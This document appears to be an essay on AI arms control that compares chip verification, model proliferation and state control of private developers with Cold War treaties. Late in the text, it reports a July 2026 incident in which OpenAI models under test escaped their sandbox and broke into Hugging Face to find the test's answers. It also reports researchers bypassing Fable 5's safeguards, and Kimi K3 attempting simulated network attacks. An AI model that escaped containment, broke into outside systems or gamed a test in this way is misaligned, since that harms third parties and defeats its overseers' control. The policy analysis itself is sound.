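For some purposes, such as a cyberattack, the number of capable agents a country can run at once may measure its strength better than the size of any training run. But agents are hard to count, because an operator can start another by running the same file again, then stop it a minute later. It is also unclear what counts as one agent, since a faster agent might do the work of ten slower ones, and an agent can divide its task among helpers. The only firm limit is the number of chips available, so inspectors who wanted to count agents would have to find out what the chips were doing.

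Two forecasters at the AI Futures Project have proposed something close to a unit that a treaty could count. Under the scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), each company would record every job on its chips, with the type of work and the number of chip-hours. It would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on research into stronger AI and 19 per cent on serving customers. The paper proposes capping the research share at 15 per cent, and compute used by agents that help with this research would count towards the cap.

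Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on verified accounts of how compute is used, because a company can evade any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. This seems right, and it applies to governments as well. But the share of compute spent on research is an odd thing to limit in a treaty between rivals, because a country that doubles its chips can do twice as much research under a 15 per cent cap. Deciding what counts as research would also often require judgment, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't give a crisp definition of research that makes AI more capable. Their scheme is designed for companies that accept an outside auditor, which is far easier to arrange than accepting one chosen by a rival government.

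Instead of capping compute, a treaty could bar developers from using their own models above a set capability level for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good or slightly better, and would ideally use both. Either policy would require someone to check the chips.

### What exists and what is still on paper

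Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification was an early attempt to judge how hard this checking would be. It covered treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure and had detected the few known attempts at serious cheating, though undiscovered attempts would not appear in this record. Weaker systems failed. International inspectors once concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

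Baker concluded that checking large training runs could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, with similar or lower direct inspection costs. Engineers would first have to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could strengthen later. Iraq's example suggests that hidden data centres deserve at least as much attention as declared ones. But in later research, Koopmanschap and Barten find that detecting hidden sites is the first task to become impossible as dangerous training needs less compute.

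*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, gives the most detailed account of the technical options. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that a failure in one need not ruin the whole system. The six are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The table compares these and other methods.

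| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite searches | Researchers already find large data centres this way | A reliable way to find small or hidden ones |
| Chip registry | Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of frontier chips to an owner | A compulsory record of where each chip is |
| On-chip mechanisms | Some chips can already check their own software and protect data during processing | Designs that a rival government could trust |
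| Traffic monitors between chips | Designs | Tested devices, and software that can recognise forbidden work |
| Power monitoring | Ordinary meters | A proven way to match power use with declared work |
| Permanent inspectors in data centres | A long record at nuclear sites | An agreement to admit them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Programmes that could start with little preparation | Evidence that people in a closed state would speak |

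Existing security features mostly protect a chip's owner and the owner's customers from hackers. A treaty needs chips whose reports stay accurate even when the owner tries to falsify them, which is harder to achieve. Baker and colleagues expect determined governments to bypass the chip features and external devices until engineers have done substantially more work on them.

That work was still unfinished in November 2026, when American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe verification methods of varying maturity and call for more research and testing. Their paper is politically useful because experts from both countries wrote it together, though it doesn't commit either government. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers have also asked Washington to support an international effort to build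 verification tools, in an open letter cited in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

### What an inspector would learn

Even with better instruments, an AI treaty would face a political difficulty that affects all arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that rivals seldom agree to stop arming, even when both would save money by doing so, because inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the country being inspected. Sometimes inspectors would need to see more than a government can safely show, and then there will be no deal, even if both sides would have kept it.

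The information that proves compliance can also reveal a country's other weapons or help an enemy choose targets, as the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains. Concerns about proprietary information also led the United States to reject a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). SALT mostly avoided the problem because satellites could count silos without showing how accurate the missiles inside them were.

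Suppose China declares that a data centre with 50,000 chips serves only civilian customers, and American inspectors want to be sure that nobody is training a large model there. They could start with a power meter at the fence. It would reveal almost no secrets, but it would show only that the chips were busy, not whether they were training a model.

Next they could monitor the cables between the chips. In conventional training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while serving customers requires much less of this traffic. The traffic is therefore better evidence of training, but monitoring it also reveals how the developer organises its computers. The evidence is also becoming less conclusive, because in one common form of training a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and while it makes those attempts, the chips work much as they do when serving customers.

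To be certain, the inspectors would have to examine the software and the model. This is where AI differs most from nuclear weapons, because an inspector can't leave with a warhead but could take the model by copying its parameters. Even an honest inspector would see customers' data and learn where the cooling and power lines run, which would help a saboteur.

Engineers have proposed doing the most sensitive checks by machine. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at regular points and send the inspectors a sealed code for each copy, but not the copy itself. The inspectors would then choose stretches of the run at random. A small computer that both sides had examined and locked would repeat those stretches and report only whether the results matched. If 5 per cent of the record were false, checking 60 stretches would expose the fraud about 95 times in 100.

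This is a clever answer to the trade-off, but it has gaps. Chips don't always give the same result twice, so the locked computer has to allow for small differences, and a developer could try to hide cheating within that allowance. Both governments would also have to trust the chips in that computer. The test checks only the training that a developer declares, so it can't find an undeclared run in another building.

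*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes a blunter approach, requiring continuous checks at declared sites and requiring owners to switch off their chips where the checks can't give enough assurance. Switching them off would avoid exposing secrets but would also end the income from those chips, so governments would probably accept this rule only if they were very afraid of AI.

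A recent inspection in the United States shows that the pressure for secrecy is strong even between parties on good terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. American readers who trust METR can accept its conclusions without the evidence, but the Chinese government would have much less reason to accept an American inspector's word. Anthropic would presumably also show a Chinese inspector less than it showed METR.

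### Thirty months of talks

The SALT I talks began on 17 November 1969 and ended with the signing on 26 May 1972, just over 30 months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double a little over eight times in 30 months, growing by a factor of about 320. If the best model when the talks began could do a task that takes a person an hour, the best model at the signing could do one that takes a person eight working weeks.

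This projection assumes that the trend continues, and the uncertainty about the length of horizons applies here too. The estimated rate of growth is more reliable, since the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Even if horizons took twice as long to double, they would grow about eighteenfold during the talks.

SALT's negotiators had a much steadier quantity to count. The number of modern Soviet land-based launchers rose by only 3 per cent between 1970 and 1972. But they too had trouble with the technology that was changing quickly, which was MIRVs. The United States finished its main MIRV tests within a year of the first session.

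Limits on capability or training operations would be the most likely to go out of date during negotiations. Chip factories and large data centres take years to build, so limits on them would still be relevant after 30 months of talks. For things that change faster, the governments could agree on a procedure for changing the limit, such as an automatic cut every six months or a technical commission that resets it. Such a commission would need authority to change the limits itself, which Washington and Moscow did not give SALT's Standing Consultative Commission in 1972. It could only propose amendments.

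### When a rough limit is good enough

Supporters of AI agreements can reply that a limit doesn't have to be exact. SALT survived large errors in each side's information about the other's missiles. In the supplements to their proposal, Dean and Larsen say that a company could game their basic accounting method, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

Whether an error matters depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Suppose each country declares 5 million chips and one hides another 100,000. If the aim is to stop either side from gaining a large overall lead, the other country can probably tolerate this 2 per cent violation. The same was true of launchers, because 20 extra Soviet silos would not have changed the nuclear balance.

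If the aim is to prevent anyone from building a particular kind of dangerous model, such as one that could disable a country's power grid by itself, the same 100,000 chips could be a disaster, because one successful training run is enough. A rough limit could still help if it were set far below the dangerous level, but better algorithms would shrink the margin. At Epoch AI's 2024 rate, a tenfold margin would last about 27 months, less time than the SALT I talks took.

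Governments sometimes accept weak monitoring. In a 2026 book on arms control, Jane Vaynman finds that rivals who had relied on informal understandings may turn to lightly monitored agreements when political change at home makes the future uncertain. Baker's history also supports starting with an imperfect system, since each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed a weaker one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

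On this evidence, a chip registry looks like the most sensible place to start. It would reveal little about any model, and it would become more complete as older, unregistered chips wore out. It would not show how the chips were being used, but later negotiators would know roughly how much compute they had to account for.

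## What changes when the technology is civilian and spreads?

During détente, only governments had a use for long-range nuclear missiles, so a ceiling on launchers took nothing away from civilians. But hospitals, banks and armies can all use the same AI model, so a limit on AI would restrict civilian uses and be hard to check. Models also spread in a way missiles don't, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore fail even if both governments kept it.

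### Two variables

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments have managed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. They use two variables to explain it.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether manufacturers build the military and civilian versions the same way, where owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, a government needs inspectors or very good intelligence to detect cheating.

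*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors sent to check one thing also see many others. The two variables together give four predictions.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, since checking needs little access and reveals little (missiles in silos) | Agreements that rely on satellites or restricted inspections (warships, tanks) |
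| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear material) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, from torpedoes to drones. Five fell into the dead zone for at least part of their history, and governments reached an agreement on only one of the five, biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave politics out of the theory, but they accept that the balance of power matters too.

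Détente provides an unusually good comparison because the same two governments were negotiating about two technologies at once. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Their negotiators were also trying to ban anti-satellite weapons, but those talks stalled months before the invasion of Afghanistan. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to suggest how Moscow could check that the Shuttle was harmless.

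### Placing missiles, biology and AI

Missiles in silos belong in the most favourable box because a silo looks nothing like a space centre, and long-range rockets had only two uses, carrying warheads and launching satellites. In the early 1960s, however, missiles and space rockets stood on similar pads above ground. When Washington proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well, and Moscow refused. The Soviet Union was also far behind at the time, which gave it another reason to refuse. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, and American intelligence could easily tell them from space rockets.

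Civilian and military uses of biology are hard to tell apart. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Armies have had few uses for germs, but civilian industry has many, so inspectors would see valuable trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put biology since 1953 in the dead zone.

Biology's placement is open to doubt because chemical technology gets the same scores, low distinguishability with few military uses and many civilian ones, but is put in the box for agreements with intrusive inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, and chemical companies pressed for limits on what the inspectors could see. The two variables therefore can't explain by themselves why chemistry got inspectors and biology did not. Quantity may be part of the reason, since an army needs tonnes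 of nerve gas but can grow a stock of anthrax from a small sample.

AI fits the dead zone better than biology does. A military model and a civilian one are the same kind of file, and developers train them in the same way. An army may run its models on a separate network, but outsiders can't see that. Converting a model from one use to the other can take as little as a new set of instructions. AI is also highly integrated in both the military and civilian sectors, and armies are finding uses for it in almost everything they do. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail.

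That forecast goes beyond their evidence, however. Their 24 cases cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but exclude technologies that only make weapons work better, such as electricity, and much military AI is of that kind. Chips and data centres are also easier to observe than AI models, so Daley places frontier computing somewhere between missiles and biology.

The theory is still useful for technologies in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what governments do rather than what they possess, because the other side can observe the effects of an action. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked this way. But a victim can respond only after the damage is done.

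They have since proposed a way to move AI out of the dead zone, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Governments could require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on its own type of hardware or stay on separate networks. Similar choices about deployment made military rockets distinguishable from civilian ones, but the superpowers already had a reason to put missiles in silos, which protected them from attack. A watermark has no such military benefit, and an army with something to hide would leave it off.

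### A ban without inspectors

The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, dates from the height of détente. Governments signed it in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. It took effect on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. According to NTI, an American security organisation, they kept the right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The same fermenter could therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owner meant to do with it.

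The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969 and backed a British proposal for a ban. The Soviet Union agreed to a ban in 1971, but only without provisions for checking compliance, and Britain and the United States accepted this. Cross (2021) reports that American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept on-site checks of any kind, and that the American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement". The United States risked little by accepting, because it had already given up biological weapons and could deter a biological attack with nuclear ones.

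The Soviet Union then built a very large secret programme. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) dates its Biopreparat network to 1973, the year after the signing. Biopreparat turned smallpox and the Marburg virus into weapons in facilities that were supposed to develop vaccines.

In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, but the Convention gave it no right to inspect the site. It could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Proof of the network came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who described it after defecting to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted the truth about Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed.

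### What the case means for promises about AI

Wasil and colleagues conclude from this history that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification. That is hard to dispute for a ban on possessing something. Biopreparat employed many thousands of people, yet it hid behind real vaccine work for sixteen years before a senior insider defected. This is a worrying precedent for relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI programme, because even a sixteen-month delay would be serious in AI.

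Suspicion made the problem worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after emigrating that Soviet officials had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They had no inspectors in the United States either, so nothing corrected their mistake. If American officials assume that China's army ignores the Shenzhen understanding on human control, and Chinese officials assume the same about the Pentagon, both may quietly stop observing it.

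The case does not show that inspections would have stopped the Soviet programme. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand, but the visitors still saw equipment that was hard to explain as part of vaccine work. They knew where to go because Pasechnik had told them. Without a defector's help, inspectors might have spent years visiting ordinary civilian plants, such as breweries.

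An unverified promise can still be worth something. The United States kept its promise under the Biological Weapons Convention, and so, as far as anyone knows, did most other members. A promise without checks is safest when the forbidden thing isn't very useful, and most governments saw germs as slow, unreliable weapons that might infect their own troops. They see AI as extremely useful, so a promise to do without some kind of military AI would be much harder to keep. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is closer to the germ weapons case, because it gives up something less useful.

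### Four ways that AI spreads

AI spreads most directly through open-weight releases, which let users alter a model and remove its safeguards. Chinese companies now lead in such releases. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people discussed used to be almost always Meta's, but that over the previous year they had all come from China.

Developers can also copy a model's abilities without copying its files. In *distillation*, a developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers from scratch. The leading model's owner can close suspicious accounts, but it can't block everyone because it makes its money by answering questions. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model.

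Published research is the oldest way AI spreads. The design behind nearly all of today's language models comes from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. A developer without enough chips can also rent them by the hour, often in another country.

Followers also need less computing power than the leaders did. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high in January 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Training Kimi K2.5 took roughly a tenth as many operations as training GPT-5, although Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

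### How far behind are the open models?

Several organisations have measured the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. They include CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose estimate The Decoder quotes. Others are Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

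| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | The best open models with the best closed ones | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | By July 2026 | Open models with the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | 93 days |
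| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, an American open model | 177 days |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Open models tend to do better on published tests than on private ones, where the lag can be almost twice as long. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. The trend may also reverse. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

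The lag also depends on the ability in question, as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed. Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking of written answers, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model trailed the best American models at hacking. The testers asked models to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test of 41 tasks, the best American models took full control of the target program in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

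Distillation may explain some of this, because a model that learns from another's answers will learn little about hacking if the original refuses to discuss it. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This result is weaker than it sounds because the simulated network had no defenders, though it still suggests that a free model can attack a small, badly protected company by itself once someone has given it a way in.

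### Why a bargain between two leaks

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that no company in either country will publish a model that can carry out such attacks reliably. Ten developers elsewhere could eventually build one, and each has, say, a one in ten chance of publishing it in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is about 35 per cent in the first year and 12 per cent over two years. A single release would be enough to make the model available to everyone, because anyone could then download it.

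Nuclear missiles did not spread the way a civilian technology can. Britain, France and China all had them in the 1970s, and SALT covered none of theirs. Moscow complained about the British and French submarines, but a hundred or so extra launchers did not upset a balance of about two thousand on each side, and no other country could copy them.

The technology may spread more slowly than the example implies. Kissinger and Allison argued in 2023 that only the United States and China could train the most advanced models, so developers elsewhere probably need extra time. Those developers also learn from the leaders by distilling their models and reading their papers. If American and Chinese companies held back a dangerous ability, everyone else would lose those examples. A bilateral agreement could therefore delay the ability's spread, perhaps by a year or two, but not prevent it permanently.

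Daley similarly argues that a real system for monitoring training runs would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services, because a developer can split a run between countries. Vaynman and Volpe's 2025 chapter goes further, arguing that a deal between two powers is not enough. It proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for military AI and require outsiders to accept them in return for access to the technology.

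### How the rivals stopped others from getting the bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons and worked together on it for most of the Cold War. In August 1967, while American forces were fighting Soviet-armed North Vietnam, the two countries presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments signed it in July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a rather weak promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament.

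Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why governments let inspectors in. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for Moscow, but they also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

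India had refused to sign the treaty, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London the next year and agreed on common rules for nuclear sales. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Vaynman and Volpe's chapter, its members also wanted to compete for sales on fair terms. A country that insisted on strict conditions by itself would have lost the sale to one that did not.

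The two governments even shared intelligence about southern Africa, where they had backed opposite sides in Angola's civil war in 1975. In August 1977 Brezhnev told Carter that Soviet satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed it, and Western pressure made South Africa call off the test. The cooperation stopped the test, but South Africa later built six bombs in secret.

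The United States sometimes put its rivalry with the Soviet Union ahead of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance, so in 1981 it waived sanctions over the nuclear programme that led to Pakistan's 1998 bomb test.

### Does fear of terrorists and criminals give the same motive?

Washington and Beijing both have reason to worry about the spread of AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will not free a great power from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He thinks the larger danger is that AI helps individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Such a group could strike Shanghai as easily as Chicago. UK AISI, quoted by The Decoder, warns that the growing hacking capabilities of open models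 create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep their own bombs while denying them to others. Washington and Beijing could have a partly similar motive to agree that developers must test models for dangerous abilities and must not publish the weights of any that have them. Both armies could still use such models, so neither government would have to trust the other with its military security.

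The resemblance is weaker in other respects.

| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives something up | Mainly countries without the bomb | Mainly companies that publish models, many of them Chinese |
| What suppliers can withhold | Reactors, enrichment plants, uranium | Chips and unpublished models |
| What happens after a leak | The new owner still has to make each bomb | Anyone can copy the model for almost nothing |
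| Who might misuse it | Governments, which others can press or punish | Criminals and terrorists as well |

The first row probably describes the biggest obstacle. In 1968 Moscow and Washington asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons while keeping their own. A rule against publishing dangerous models would burden China more than the United States, because Chinese companies win users abroad by giving their models away, while the leading American companies already keep theirs closed. Chinese officials could reasonably see the rule as an American attempt to remove cheap competition. They might want something in return, as the non-nuclear states did in 1968.

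The burden would be lighter if the rule covered only a few abilities, such as carrying out a complete network attack or helping to design a pathogen. Moonshot could then publish a model that writes excellent software, as long as testers found that it couldn't do those things. But skill at writing software is closely related to skill at attacking networks, since a model that can find flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker. Negotiators would have to choose a threshold, and the lower they set it, the more sales Chinese developers would lose.

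Withholding the technology also works less well. Vaynman and Volpe argue in their chapter that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. That seems wrong for the most advanced chips, since TSMC makes almost all of them. A suppliers' group for chips is therefore conceivable, but Washington currently aims its chip controls at China, so Beijing would be joining a group directed against itself. Even a successful group could slow only the training of new models, because criminals with a published model need just enough hardware to run it.

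This makes timing more important than it was for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was still useful after five countries had the bomb, because each additional country had to obtain its own uranium or plutonium. But a rule against publishing a dangerous ability has to be in force before the first release. If open models keep trailing by four to eight months, an open model that matches the American hacking results of July 2026 should appear between November 2026 and March 2027.

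## Can governments make promises for private developers?

When Nixon signed SALT I, he limited weapons his own government owned. Boeing built the Minuteman missiles, but the Air Force was their only buyer, so Washington could keep the freeze on launchers by not ordering more. Companies build and run today's most capable AI models, and are usually the first to learn what they can do. If Trump makes a promise to Xi about AI, he is often promising what OpenAI or Google will do, and Xi is in the same position with Alibaba or Moonshot.

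A government may not know that an incident has happened at a private developer. It may know but lack the legal power to make the company act. Or it may have that power but need the company's own engineers to tell it what to order.

### Who finds out first

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software bugs into working attacks, and had removed their safeguards for the test. The models escaped the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the test's answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models as the cause on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that between those dates, Hugging Face knew an AI agent had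 taken tens of thousands of actions on its systems but not which model was behind it.

If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked about it through the AI incident channel that weekend, Washington might have been unable to answer accurately for up to ten days, unless OpenAI had already told it what happened.

The White House was monitoring the incident after OpenAI's announcement, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that what officials learn depends on what the company chooses to disclose. It says Congress should ask whether OpenAI noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, and whether the company had any rules about when to tell the government.

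California has a reporting law, SB 53, but it gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and they report to the state's emergency office, not the federal government. Its definition of loss of control requires death or injury, so it may not cover a case like the Hugging Face incident. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

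### How treaties have reached private companies

Under ordinary international law, a state is responsible for a company's conduct only if it directed that conduct or later adopted it as its own, though it can also be at fault for failing to prevent harm. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a much stricter rule for space. In 1962, Moscow wanted to reserve space for governments, while Washington wanted to allow companies such as AT&T, whose first communications satellite was launched that year. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty settled the dispute by allowing companies to operate in space but requiring "authorization and continuing supervision" by a state, which is responsible for their activities as if they were its own.

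The treaty does not regulate companies directly, so each member has to pass laws that do. The American system failed in a small way in January 2018, when Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission, fearing they were too small to track. The regulator learned of the launch only afterwards, and the company paid a $900,000 penalty. Licensing did not prevent the launch, but it gave the government a rule to enforce and other companies a reason to wait for permission.

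Nuclear safeguards reach further into private business. Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a government without nuclear weapons must keep a national account of the nuclear material in its country, whoever owns it. A private power company measures its uranium and reports to a national office, which reports to the agency, and inspectors visit the plant to check the figures against the material. The United States did not have to accept these inspections, but in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to them, partly to answer foreign complaints that safeguards would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The agency has inspected only a few American plants, but licensed companies must let its inspectors in.

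An AI version of Article VI could be a single sentence, but a state that signed it would have to pass extensive legislation.

| Duty of the state | Precedent | What an AI law would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Launch licences | A licence to train or release models above a set level |
| Supervise | Conditions attached to licences | Oversight of models that a company uses or tests internally |
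| Keep accounts | National records of nuclear material | A register of chips and large training runs |
| Report | Government reports to the nuclear agency | A company duty to report serious incidents within hours |
| Admit inspectors | Rules for licensed nuclear plants | A right to enter data centres, with a warrant if the owner objects |
| Pay for damage | The 1972 convention on damage by space objects | Compensation for foreign victims, which the state could recover from the company |

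Lawmakers are most likely to leave out the second row. OpenAI was still testing the two models that broke into Hugging Face inside the company, and one was unreleased, so a law that covered only releases would have missed the incident. The warrant in the fifth row comes from the American law on chemical weapons inspections, which lets a company refuse inspectors entry until a judge approves it.

Enforcement would also be harder than in the precedents, because a training run is easier to hide than a rocket launch or a reactor. The licence would therefore depend on the chip register.

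### What Washington can order

The regular American arrangement is voluntary. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress and that the courts would have stopped an attempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the arrangement would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short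 to find the dangers.

Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power. On 9 June, Anthropic had released a model called Fable 5, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

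The government has not published the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department probably used a 2018 export control law that lets it privately tell a company that the company needs a licence. The department often does this for sales of chip-making equipment to China, but it had never issued an order this broad.

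The episode also shows how much officials relied on companies to judge the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order did not keep any new capability from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it says that government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

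In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". These promises would give officials more knowledge, but testers who depend on a company's computers and engineers are not very independent of it. Companies also supply ideas for legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI offered a complete federal framework while Washington was still looking for an approach.

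The export control power is seriously limited as a tool for an agreement with China. It can keep foreigners from using a model, but an order like the one of 12 June does not stop an American company from training a stronger model or using it internally with American staff. Export controls also do little once a developer has published a model's weights. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

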